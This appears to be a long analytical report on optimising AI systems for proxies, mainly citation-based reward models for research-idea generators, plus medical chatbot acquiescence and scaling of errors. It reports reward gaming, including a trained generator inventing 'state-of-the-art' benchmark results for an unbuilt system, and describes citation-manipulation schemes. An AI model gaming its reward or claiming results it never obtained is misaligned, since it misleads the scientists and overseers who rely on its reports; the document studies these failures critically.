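Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini are the best evidence that a chatbot can combine empathy with sound medicine. Both had the same instruction to be empathetic as the other models, and neither gave in to the patient in any of its 75 consultations. With that many trials, the true acquiescence rate could still be as high as about 5%. The panel also judged all their refusals appropriate, meaning that the model had addressed the patient's concern and offered an explanation, an alternative or advice on when to seek further help.

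But the researchers did not score empathy or communication quality, so the two models may have been correct without being comforting. Real patients would have to rate the refusals to settle this, because the simulated patient was instructed to stay dissatisfied until the model granted its request.

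## What citation counts capture and what they miss

A paper's citation count can be a poor guide to its value, much as patients' approval can be a poor guide to an answer's accuracy. A biologist may cite a paper because an experiment uses its method, because it supplies background, or because it seems wrong and needs a response. Authors also cite colleagues and possible reviewers out of courtesy, and they cite papers they happen to have seen, which favours well-known researchers and journals. A citation count gives all these references equal weight.

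Citation counts also depend on a paper's field and age. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers and found that average citations varied widely between fields, and even between branches of genetics. Older papers have had more time to collect citations. Tong and colleagues reduced both effects by comparing papers only with others from the same field and year.

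Across 3.29 million papers, Fire and Guestrin found that a paper's citations after five years also correlated with its number of references (0.48), the length of its abstract (0.26) and its number of authors (0.22). Adding references would not necessarily attract citations, because review articles have long reference lists and are widely cited for other reasons. But a model trained to predict citations could learn to give papers higher scores for these features, whatever the reason for the correlation.

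### Early luck and fame

Researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper that already has citations is more likely to gain new ones. Network scientists call this *preferential attachment*, and it can turn a small early lead into a large one.

Suppose two equally good papers on the same question appear on the same day, and the next 100 researchers each cite one of them. Each researcher picks a paper with a probability proportional to its current citations plus one, so the first researcher is equally likely to cite either. If paper A gets the first three citations, its chance of getting the fourth is 4/5, and on average it ends up with about 81 citations to paper B's 19.

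In this model, every possible split of the 100 citations is equally likely before the first citation, so there is about a 51% chance that one paper will finish with at least three times as many as the other. If the researchers ignored earlier citations and chose between the papers by coin toss, that chance would be less than one in a million.

Luck need not bias a model trained on thousands of such pairs, since it favours either paper equally often. Fame is a bigger problem because it favours the same people each time. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, cite research showing that papers by prominent authors get kinder reviews and then collect citations faster. A model given only titles and abstracts doesn't have the authors' names, but it could still learn to give higher scores to the topics and phrasing of famous laboratories.

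Language models may be strengthening this advantage. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references for works that do not exist. Real researchers named in the invented references had on average 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. In papers with invented references, the genuine references also leaned towards prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues call this second finding suggestive. It could also be because these papers tend to come from less experienced authors, who may know only the famous names in their field.

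### What the counts get right

Citation counts contain some information about quality. The information scientist Mike Thelwall and colleagues reported in 2023 that citation counts, adjusted for field, correlated positively with expert reviewers' scores in all 34 subject areas of Britain's national research assessment, with correlations from about 0.1 to 0.5. Under the best-of-n formula given earlier, choosing the most cited of ten papers would raise expected quality by about 0.77 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.15 at a correlation of 0.1.

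Citations also fall when a journal retracts (formally withdraws) a paper, evidently because researchers notice when a paper is publicly discredited. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) describes two studies in which retracted biomedical papers lost 65% and 69% of their yearly citations compared with similar papers.

In an essay discussed in Language Hat's blog post *How Citations Ruined Science*, David Oks reports that the h-index predicted scientific awards fairly well in 2010 but had no correlation with them by 2019. (A researcher has an h-index of h if h of their papers have at least h citations each.) Growing author lists may be partly responsible, since each co-author normally gets full credit for a paper's citations. Fire and Guestrin found an average of 4.51 authors per paper in 2014, up from 1.41 in 1900, and some recent papers listed more than 3,000.

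Awards are also a doubtful standard. David Marjanović, a researcher who commented on the essay, argues that they depend heavily on which societies a scientist has joined and are at worst a popularity contest. The correlation could therefore have disappeared because of changes in awards as well as in citations.

### Late recognition, methods and reviews

Some important work goes almost uncited for decades, as Mendel's paper on inheritance did. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper questioning whether quantum mechanics was complete received most of its citations after 1990, when physicists had begun to build technologies on the effect it described. A system that counted only the first few years of citations would give both papers low scores.

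Citation counts favour methods papers and review articles. A 1951 paper by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on measuring protein in a solution has more than 300,000 citations, many times as many as Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA. Lowry's method was extremely useful, but the paper's count mainly reflects how many laboratories needed to measure protein. Review articles gain citations because an author can cite one review instead of the dozens of studies it summarises.

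Success can eventually reduce the number of citations a paper receives each year. Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* describes a common pattern in which a surprising paper attracts attention and others build on it. After five or ten years, researchers cite the newer papers and the original's count grows more slowly. A yearly count would then suggest declining interest in the idea that started the field.

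### Findings that fail to replicate

A more serious question for a research AI is whether highly cited findings are more likely to be true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers whose experiments three replication projects had repeated. The papers came from psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant result in the same direction.

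By the end of 2019, the papers that failed this test averaged 153 more citations than those that passed, or about 16 more a year. Experts who bet on the results beforehand predicted fairly well which findings would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that journals may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, although they acknowledge that their data cannot establish a cause.

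Researchers dispute the size of the citation gap and even whether it exists. Coupé and Reed note that two other studies, which used only the psychology project, found no difference in citations. The estimated gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, where the replication project covered only 21 papers. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy combined all the replication projects without statistical adjustments, they found a slight relationship in the opposite direction.

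The blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) argues against calling a paper "replicable" or "nonreplicable" based on one replication study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which reports on a much larger project, shows how much the definition of replication matters. Of the 164 papers tested, about 49% replicated by the usual test of statistical significance, but the figure ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 tests.

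If Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right, optimising for citations would favour findings that fail to replicate. Even if the sceptical findings are correct, and replicable and non-replicable papers are cited equally often, a developer could not use citation counts to tell which findings will hold up.

Citations also seem slow to reflect failed replications. After the replication projects published their results, only 12% of new citations to papers that had failed to replicate mentioned the failure. Coupé and Reed studied 204 economics papers, 111 of which had been contradicted by a replication. They matched papers to others with nearly identical citation histories and found no sign that a failed replication reduced later citations.

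In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala reached a similar conclusion about critical comments in the *American Economic Review*. Few researchers cited the comments, and citations of the papers they criticised did not fall even when a comment identified substantial problems. But the critics and the original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution was still valid, so some later citations may have been reasonable.

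Retraction reduces citations much more, but researchers still cite retracted papers, sometimes favourably. Several of the most cited retracted papers have gained more citations since their retraction than they had before it. Journals also retract papers only in extreme cases, so many weak findings carry no formal warning.

### How researchers raise their counts

Citation counts can affect whether scientists are hired or promoted. Ibrahim and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 staff at ten leading universities to ask how they judge candidates for jobs and promotion. Most of the 574 who replied consider citations, and more than 60% of those who do get the numbers mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work. Because so few people replied, the exact proportions are uncertain.

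Fire and Guestrin looked for signs that such pressure had changed how scientists publish. Researchers who began their careers in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who began in 2000. Papers became shorter, and their reference lists grew. The share of papers that cited earlier work by one of their own authors rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014.

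They interpret these trends as Goodhart's law at work, but most have innocent explanations too. As research teams grow, they have more earlier work of their own to cite, so self-citation would rise even if nobody tried to inflate a count. About 72% of papers from 2009 in the data had no citations after five years, but that figure includes news items and letters. Among papers with at least five references, the share was about 26%.

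Deliberate fraud is easier to recognise. Ibrahim and colleagues invented a scientist, used ChatGPT to write 20 papers under that name and uploaded them to three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. The papers cited only one another and some nonexistent papers. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and ranked them 36th among researchers on fake news. One server later deleted the papers, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

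The researchers then paid $300 for 50 more citations, which appeared in five papers within 40 days. Four of the papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. Elsewhere, they found a paper with three pages of double-spaced text and more than 200 references, 167 of them to one author.

A developer could avoid some of this by using a more selective database. Five researchers with suspicious profiles lost 96% of their peak-year citations when Ibrahim and colleagues switched from Google Scholar to Scopus, which indexes only journals that a board has approved. Similar researchers with ordinary profiles lost 43%. But the company that sold the citations offered placements in 22 journals, 14 of which were in Scopus.

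Recent evidence suggests that the trade in citations continues. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found no sign that Google Scholar had acted, almost a year after a cat named Larry became the most highly cited cat on the service. According to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, companies that once sold fabricated papers increasingly sell citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50, perhaps because customers can now generate the papers themselves.

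In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) traced 2,988 papers to five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a social network for scientists. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One researcher got 22 of 27 citations from papers in these groups, and another got 224 of 436. They could collect only about a quarter of all references from the website, so some lists that appear identical may match only in part. But that would not explain why the same few people received so many of the citations.

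A researcher who gains citations from fake papers may not have bought them. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes reworded copies of real papers, with invented authors and irrelevant references. Two researchers who received many of the citations denied any involvement and asked for the fake papers to be removed. The scientists who uncovered the network point out that someone could use the same method to make a rival look dishonest.

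Carelessness also distorts citation counts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They base this on the rise in untraceable references since language models came into wide use. *GhostCite* (2026) argues that such references undermine the h-index and journal rankings. An invented reference can't raise the count of a real paper, but the experiment with the invented scientist shows that Google Scholar may list the non-existent paper and credit its supposed author.

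### What science is for

How much these faults matter depends on what research AI is supposed to achieve. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) argues that the aim of fundamental science is human understanding, and that scientists should be able to explain why something happens and what would have happened under different conditions. By this standard, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, leaves work unfinished because it doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do.

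One proposal is to judge AI systems by whether scientists can trace a claim back to its evidence, test it and reason with it. The claim should also fit established knowledge or openly conflict with it, and come with an accurate statement of its uncertainty. Those who propose this regard the h-index and conference acceptance rates as "social byproducts of science" and criticise AI systems that optimise for acceptance.

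One can accept most of this and still define the goal of science more broadly, as true and useful knowledge. By that definition, AlphaFold has already contributed a great deal, because its predicted protein shapes help researchers design drugs whether or not anyone understands how proteins fold. Citations would still be a proxy for the goal under either definition.

An opposing view is that adoption by other scientists is itself a fair standard. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that when scientists choose between rival frameworks, no authority is higher than the agreement of their community. Nobody can compare a new theory directly with the truth, and the people best placed to judge it are those who try to use it. Marjanović adds that many scientists welcomed citation measures because the older system rewarded personal connections, and that some institutions still write job advertisements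 to fit a candidate they have already chosen.

Thais and colleagues partly agree, describing citation networks and community uptake as imperfect but useful signals of what deserves attention and trust. The disagreement is about whether uptake can be the goal. Kuhn's argument concerns scientists' considered judgement, whereas a citation may be only a courtesy or may have been bought. Uptake is also most informative when scientists choose independently what to build on. If language models increasingly select the references, an AI system could earn citations by producing papers that those models tend to select, without any scientist having judged its work.

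## Models trained to predict and to win citations

A developer who wants an AI system to earn citations first needs a way to predict them, because real citations take years to arrive. In 2021 James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented DELPHI, a machine learning system that tries to spot influential papers early. According to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021), it learned from almost 1.7 million biotechnology papers, using 29 features such as their authors, journals and citations. According to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*, it looked for papers that would be in the top 5% for centrality five years after publication. Centrality measures how well connected a paper is in a network of papers, authors and institutions.

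In a blinded test on past research, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies. Picking papers by their citations after two years would have produced about 40% false positives, and DELPHI halved that rate.

Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* reports three criticisms of the system. Anders Sandberg of Oxford cited Goodhart's law. Daniel Koch of King's College London objected that a system which defines impact mostly by citations optimises "scientific self-reference", and Andreas Bender, the director of a Berlin innovation campus, expected it to perpetuate academic biases. The lower rate of false positives doesn't answer Koch's objection, because a false positive here is a paper that failed to become influential, whether or not its findings were true. Weis had himself warned that such models might learn to rely on an author's h-index or institution.

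DELPHI can raise an alert within a year of publication, but it needs a published paper with authors, a journal and some early readers. Developers who want to reward a language model for an idea it has just written need to predict citations from the text alone.

### Teaching a model to pick the more cited paper

Tong and colleagues trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers had more citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from a pool of 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a preprint server. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow subject area and had similar dates. The more cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total, so a paper with 26 citations could be paired with one that had 18 but not one that had 20. About 83% of the pairs came from physics.

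During training, the model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning and names the one it expects to have more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong choice earns 0. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

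If six of the eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The reward depends only on the final choice, so an attempt with poor reasoning gets the same reward as one with good reasoning if both name the right paper.

The table shows the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter version, which did best on the main test. Tong and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

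| What the model had to pick | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| More cited paper, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More cited paper, published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| More cited biology preprint | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Paper with better peer-review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Paper with more online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Training clearly improved the model's ability to predict citations, though GPT-5.4, a strong general-purpose model, scored 81.6% on the main test with no special training. Some correct answers may have come from memory. One of the trained model's explanations included a citation count of more than 10,000 for a paper on 3D software, a figure that wasn't in the abstract. But memory can't account for the whole gain, because training also raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers published after the original model's release.

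All these figures come from fairly easy pairs. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The pairs for peer-review scores were easier still. Tong and colleagues took submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and dropped those on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident. They then kept only the top and bottom tenth by average score. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so the result shows the model can tell excellent papers from very bad ones.

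The model's improvement on online attention could mean that it learned to recognise either good work or popular work. Altmetric, which supplied the attention scores, counts mentions in places such as social media, news and policy documents. Tong and colleagues point out that it measures attention, not scientific quality.

Some of the model's explanations suggest that popularity plays a large part in its choices. In a comparison between a Google report on its Gemini models and a paper on extracting information from text, the explanation described the second as a strong research contribution, but the model chose the Gemini report, partly for its "brand power". In another pair, it chose a report on a new language model over a paper with computer-checked proofs because the proofs would interest fewer people. In both cases, the chosen report did receive more citations. These examples also show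 that withholding authors' names does not hide a famous laboratory when the abstract names its best-known product.

Tong and colleagues checked whether fame alone explained the results. They built 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer scientist as an author, and training still improved accuracy on these pairs. So the model had learned more than which people and institutions are famous, but a fashionable topic could still give one paper an advantage over another by the same person.

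Scientific Judge scored much lower in an outside test. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced each paper to a title, a research question, motivations, a method and an experiment plan, and left out its results. They paired papers on very similar topics, one with at least twice the citation rate of the other. Scientific Judge picked the more cited paper 60.6% of the time, the best result among 23 existing systems, where guessing would score 50%. When one paper had been accepted by a conference and the other rejected, it picked the accepted one only 51.6% of the time.

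Several differences between the tests could explain the drop, including closer topics and the lack of results. Xin and colleagues conclude that a model trained on one kind of signal does not learn to judge quality reliably. Their model, trained on a mixture of citations, peer reviews and artificial examples, reached 72.4% on the citation pairs and 67.8% on the review pairs, so the pairs were difficult but not impossible to judge.

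### Rewarding ideas for predicted citations

Tong and colleagues used their judge to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025, the generator writes eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, and the reward is the idea's win rate:

reward = comparisons won / 7

An idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 0.71. The best of eight poor ideas still earns a high reward, because each idea is compared only with the others in its group. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward within a group is always 0.5, however good the ideas are, and cannot show whether the generator is improving.

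These rewards came from a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, which scored 77.3% on the main citation test, compared with 82.7% for the larger version. The KL penalty was also very light, with a coefficient of 0.001.

To measure the effect, Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compare the generator's ideas from before and after training, and took the majority vote. They also trained a second copy of the generator using rewards from the 4-billion-parameter model before it had learned from any citations. The table gives the results for a generator with 30 billion parameters, based on 200 papers from each period. A win rate of 50% would mean no change.

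| Source of the reward | Win rate, papers from January–July 2025 | Win rate, papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Most of the gain did not depend on the 720,341 pairs. On the earlier papers, a judge without citation training raised the win rate 23 points above even, and training on the pairs added another 8.5. With only 200 papers, 8.5 points is borderline evidence of a real difference, though the 12.5-point gap on the later papers is more convincing. The untrained judge also had to predict which idea would be cited more, so it may have used information about citations from its original training. It may also have favoured features that language models generally rate highly in abstracts.

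The evaluation has a similar weakness. The three evaluators predicted which of two papers had the higher citation count, just as the judge did during training. A high win rate therefore shows that other language models also predict more citations for the new ideas. This makes it less likely that the generator merely exploited the quirks of one small judge, but different models can share the same mistakes, as the experiments with ensembles of reward models showed.

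Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. Real papers differ far more from each other than eight ideas that one model wrote in response to the same abstract. In Xin and colleagues' test, Scientific Judge agreed with two experts about which idea was better in 52% of 50 pairs written entirely by language models, about the same as guessing. On another 50 pairs, each with one idea from a person and one from a language model, it agreed only 20% of the time. The samples are small and experts' preferences are not citations, but these pairs look more like what the judge compares during training than pairs of published papers do.

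The trained generator also won 54.2% of its comparisons with the ideas of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% before training. Those three models again judged the comparisons. *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites research showing that language models can favour their own output, and any such bias would probably have worked against Scientific Thinker.

The evaluators' explanations suggest what they rewarded. In one example, the seed paper argued that a common training method mostly amplifies what a language model can already do. Before training, the generator proposed making the model's outputs more varied at an earlier stage. After training, it proposed adding a bonus for exploring uncertain answers. Gemini 3 Pro called the second idea "better-branded", while GLM-5 noted that researchers adopt and cite changes to a reward more quickly than changes that require retraining a model. Ease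 of adoption is a real advantage, but it doesn't show whether a method works.

Some researchers already use Scientific Judge to grade other systems. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) measures the quality of machine-written research proposals by how often the judge's 30-billion-parameter version predicts that they will lead to more citations than a reference proposal. A developer who trained a generator on Scientific Judge and then reported this measure would be grading the generator on much the same score it was trained to raise.

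### Sorting papers into citation bins

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue that Tong and colleagues' method of choosing between two papers ignores the size of the citation gap. They add that when the papers address different problems, the judge can rely on surface cues such as a popular topic or the way an abstract presents its results. Their own system starts from a stated research goal and scores ideas for reaching it.

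They sampled about 100,000 computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024. A language model split each paper into a research goal and a description of the idea, with instructions to leave out results and claims of superiority. Kale and colleagues then divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five bins, numbered from 0 to 4. They used half of the papers to train a reward model that predicts the bin from the goal and the idea. The predicted bin determines the reward:

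reward = 5 × bin / 4

| Bin | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, very low | up to 0.32 | 0 |
| 1, low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
| 2, medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| 3, high | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| 4, very high | 40 or more | 5 |

On papers outside its training set, the reward model chose the correct bin 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Its choice was within one bin of the correct one in 90.6% of cases. This is accurate enough to be useful for sorting papers, but much of the accuracy may come from the topic. A simple statistical model that used only the words in the research goal was right 34.5% of the time, and adding the words of the idea raised this to just 36.2%.

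The idea generator can't directly exploit differences in citations between topics, because it has to work towards the goal it is given. It writes four ideas for each goal, and the algorithm favours those with above-average rewards. Training therefore depends on how well the reward model ranks rival ideas for the same goal, which the 48.0% figure does not show. Each paper supplied only one goal and one idea, so the reward model did not learn from sets of competing ideas with known citation counts. Kale and colleagues' system avoids comparing unrelated abstracts, but it does not fully solve the problem they identified.

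The generator first learned to imitate the ideas in the other half of the papers, and reinforcement learning then raised the predicted citations of its ideas. For the final test, it wrote an idea for each of 7,472 research goals. Three OpenAI models compared each idea with the one in the real paper and judged it "impactful" if its expected scientific contribution was at least comparable. They had to reject doubtful cases. Unlike Tong and colleagues' evaluators, they considered feasibility and technical soundness instead of predicting citations, which makes the test less circular.

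| Judge | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three judge models preferred the fully trained generator to the original model, so the direction of the change is fairly secure, but how well the trained generator performs is uncertain. The share of its ideas that matched or beat the real ones was 19.9% when GPT-5.1 judged them, 50.6% with GPT-4o and 81.8% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 approved more of the original model's ideas than GPT-5.1 approved of the fully trained model's. Taking a majority vote does little to resolve this disagreement, because GPT-5.1 approved so few ideas and GPT-4.1 so many that the vote closely follows GPT-4o. The rise from 30.66% to 51.66% in the majority vote therefore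 roughly reflects GPT-4o's judgments alone.

Kale and colleagues also report a second score, which gives extra weight to success against highly cited papers. The trained generator was further from the maximum on this score than on the simple percentage, so it did best against rarely cited ideas. This could be because the judges were told the real paper's citation bin and instructed to apply a higher standard when the bin was high.

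According to Kale and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the generator's ideas more concrete, with named components and clearer steps. Concrete ideas are easier to test, and the judges were told to reject vague ones. But adding components to a description is far easier than making them work together, so extra detail could raise the approval rate without making an idea more likely to succeed.

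### Results from experiments nobody ran

One sample idea concerns cameras that must tell a real face from a photograph or mask. The goal was to combine colour, infrared and depth images without needing many labelled examples. After reinforcement learning, the generator produced a proposal for a system called the Modality-Aware Vision Transformer. The proposal included a description of the system's components and a claim that the method achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labelled examples than traditional methods.

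Nobody had built the system or run it on any dataset. The generator's instructions banned the phrase "state-of-the-art" and any discussion of evaluation. The original model's idea for the same goal described a training procedure and included no benchmark results. Kale and colleagues present the trained model's idea as impactful and credit its specialised components, but do not mention the invented result.

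This one example cannot show how often the generator invents results. Kale and colleagues print five such comparisons, and only this one includes a benchmark result for the trained model. They do not report how often such claims appeared before and after training, so the reward may not have caused them. The generator could have learned to invent results by imitating real papers, if the language model that prepared the data failed to remove some of those papers' results.

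In Tong and colleagues' samples, the generator also invents results, describing successful tests of its methods on mathematics and programming problems. The cause here is probably the instructions, which ask for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper. The generator was already inventing results before it received any reward based on citations.

Invented results are still a problem for Scientific Judge, which was trained on abstracts whose results mostly came from real experiments. In those abstracts, an impressive result was a reasonable clue that other researchers would cite the paper. A generator can write an equally impressive result without running an experiment, and this could become a side channel of the kind described earlier. Neither study tested for it, but researchers could do so by deleting the claimed results from generated ideas and scoring them again.

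*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge that sees only the finished text also cannot tell whether someone has checked a claim against earlier research. In a pilot experiment, a judge treated a citation of earlier work as a sign that the idea lacked originality. Concealing an idea's sources could therefore earn a higher score than citing them. Letting the judge search the literature did not remove the problem.

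### From predicted citations to scientific value

Two links connect the reward to scientific value. The judge has to predict citations correctly, and the more cited paper has to be the more valuable one. Suppose a judge picks the more cited of two papers 83% of the time, roughly the accuracy of Scientific Judge. Suppose also that the more cited paper is the more valuable one 70% of the time, an invented figure. The judge picks the more valuable paper either when both links hold or when both fail and the errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, the probability is

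0.83 × 0.70 + 0.17 × 0.30 = 0.63

A judge that correctly predicts which of two papers will be cited more 83% of the time would pick the more valuable paper 63% of the time. Even a perfect predictor of citations would reach only 70%.

The judge's errors may well not be independent of the errors in citations. In the best case, the judge mispredicts citations only where they are misleading, for example by preferring a sound paper that other researchers overlooked, and its agreement with value is 87%. In the worst case, all its errors fall on pairs where citations would have given the right answer, and agreement drops to 53%. A judge that has learned to recognise brands and fashionable topics will tend to reproduce the errors in citations, which lowers its agreement with value.

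The invented 70% may be too high. If citation counts and expert reviewers' scores both followed bell curves, the correlations of 0.1 to 0.5 from the British research assessment would mean that the more cited of two randomly chosen papers had the better score between 53% and 67% of the time. That share should be higher for pairs with very large citation gaps, but reviewers' scores are also only a proxy for value.

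Developers could ask scientists to rate ideas directly instead of relying on citation counts. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of hypotheses. Given pairs of biology hypotheses, the model picked the one a scientist had rated more probable in 67% of pairs, compared with 55% for the best general-purpose reward model. A scientist's rating can be wrong, but unlike a citation count, it is an estimate of whether the hypothesis is true.

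Even 63% agreement would make predicted citations a helpful guide for choosing between existing papers. Training a generator on them might still not help, because it can learn to produce whatever raises the prediction most easily, and the agreement may not hold for the ideas it then writes. Researchers could check whether quality rises and then falls, as it does in over-optimisation experiments, but they would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from another language model reading the text. Other studies, including HindSight, have compared generated ideas with later papers or carried out the ideas.

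Tong et al. and Kale et al. have shown that training can raise a reward based on citations. Neither team carried out any of the models' ideas, and none became a paper that other scientists could cite, so the studies did not measure whether real scientific value rose with the reward or diverged from it.

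## How the damage grows with the number of outputs

A fault that does little harm in one clinic or laboratory can do a great deal in a system with a high *throughput*, the number of consultations, ideas or papers it produces in a given time. Part of the increase comes simply from having more outputs. The rest arises because a single model repeats the same errors everywhere, a developer can select from more candidates, and the outputs can change the score itself. These effects grow at very different rates.

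### Volume

At a fixed error rate, harm grows in proportion to the number of outputs. Suppose a chatbot that can prescribe gives antibiotics needlessly in 3 of every 100 consultations. That would mean 90 needless prescriptions a year in a clinic with 3,000 annual consultations, and 300,000 over 10 million consultations.

Whether those 300,000 are an additional harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the chatbot replaces doctors who overprescribe by the same three points, the total stays the same. The total rises if the chatbot's error rate is higher, or if people consult it about colds for which they wouldn't have seen a doctor. The benefits of good advice also grow in proportion to the number of consultations, so volume alone can't make a helpful system harmful.

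Many Americans already use AI chatbots for health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found in a June 2026 survey that 34% of American adults use them for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) had earlier found that 32% had done so in the past year. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

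Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest single subject, the main topic of about one conversation in ten. Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI figure in IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). If one in 10,000 of them received harmful advice (an invented rate), that would be more than 30,000 people a week.

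A general-purpose chatbot can't write a prescription, and most people who use one for health also see a clinician, who may catch a mistake. But Gallup found in late 2025 that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of AI advice, which it projects to about 14 million American adults. Many of those visits may have been unnecessary, but the survey results don't show which ones.

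Paper output has also grown quickly. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied about two million preprints and looked for researchers whose text suggested they had started writing with a language model. These researchers then posted roughly a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on servers for biology and social science. Mathijs De Vaan, one of the study's leaders, explains in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that poor writing used to be a sign of poor research. Among papers written with language models, the relationship reverses, and polished, complex prose often accompanies work that journals do not accept. Editors have therefore lost a quick way to judge quality just as they have more papers to assess.

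STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years, even though it now limits each author to five. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports even faster growth at ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 20,000 submissions for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. STOC's organisers say AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems, but they also expect many more mediocre papers and fear that the total will leave reviewers no time for meaningful discussion.

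Even a very low error rate produces a noticeable number of errors when there are many outputs. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, an automated check of 97.1 million references found 4,046 that appeared to be invented, or about one in 24,000. They were spread over 2,810 papers.

### Shared error

One chatbot could do more harm than 10,000 clinicians who saw the same number of patients and made mistakes at the same rate. Some clinicians prescribe too readily and others too reluctantly, so their errors partly cancel in the total.

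Let bᵢ be the bias of clinician i, meaning the number of percentage points by which that clinician prescribes above or below the right rate. Suppose the biases are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the average bias of n clinicians is then

Var[(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/n] = nσ²/n² = σ²/n

and its standard deviation is σ/√n. For 10,000 clinicians √n is 100, so their average bias has a hundredth of the spread of one clinician's bias. If σ is 3 points and each clinician has 1,000 consultations, the total over 10 million consultations will typically be about 3,000 prescriptions too high or too low. For a single model whose bias came from the same distribution, the typical error would be 300,000.

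Real clinicians are not independent, because they share textbooks, guidelines and patients who want the same things. If any two clinicians' biases have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average becomes

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and the second term vanishes as n grows while the first does not. The table shows how quickly this reduces the clinicians' advantage.

| Correlation between clinicians' biases | Typical error over 10 million consultations |
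|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 prescriptions |
| 0.01 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 95,000 |
| 1 (equivalent to a single model) | 300,000 |

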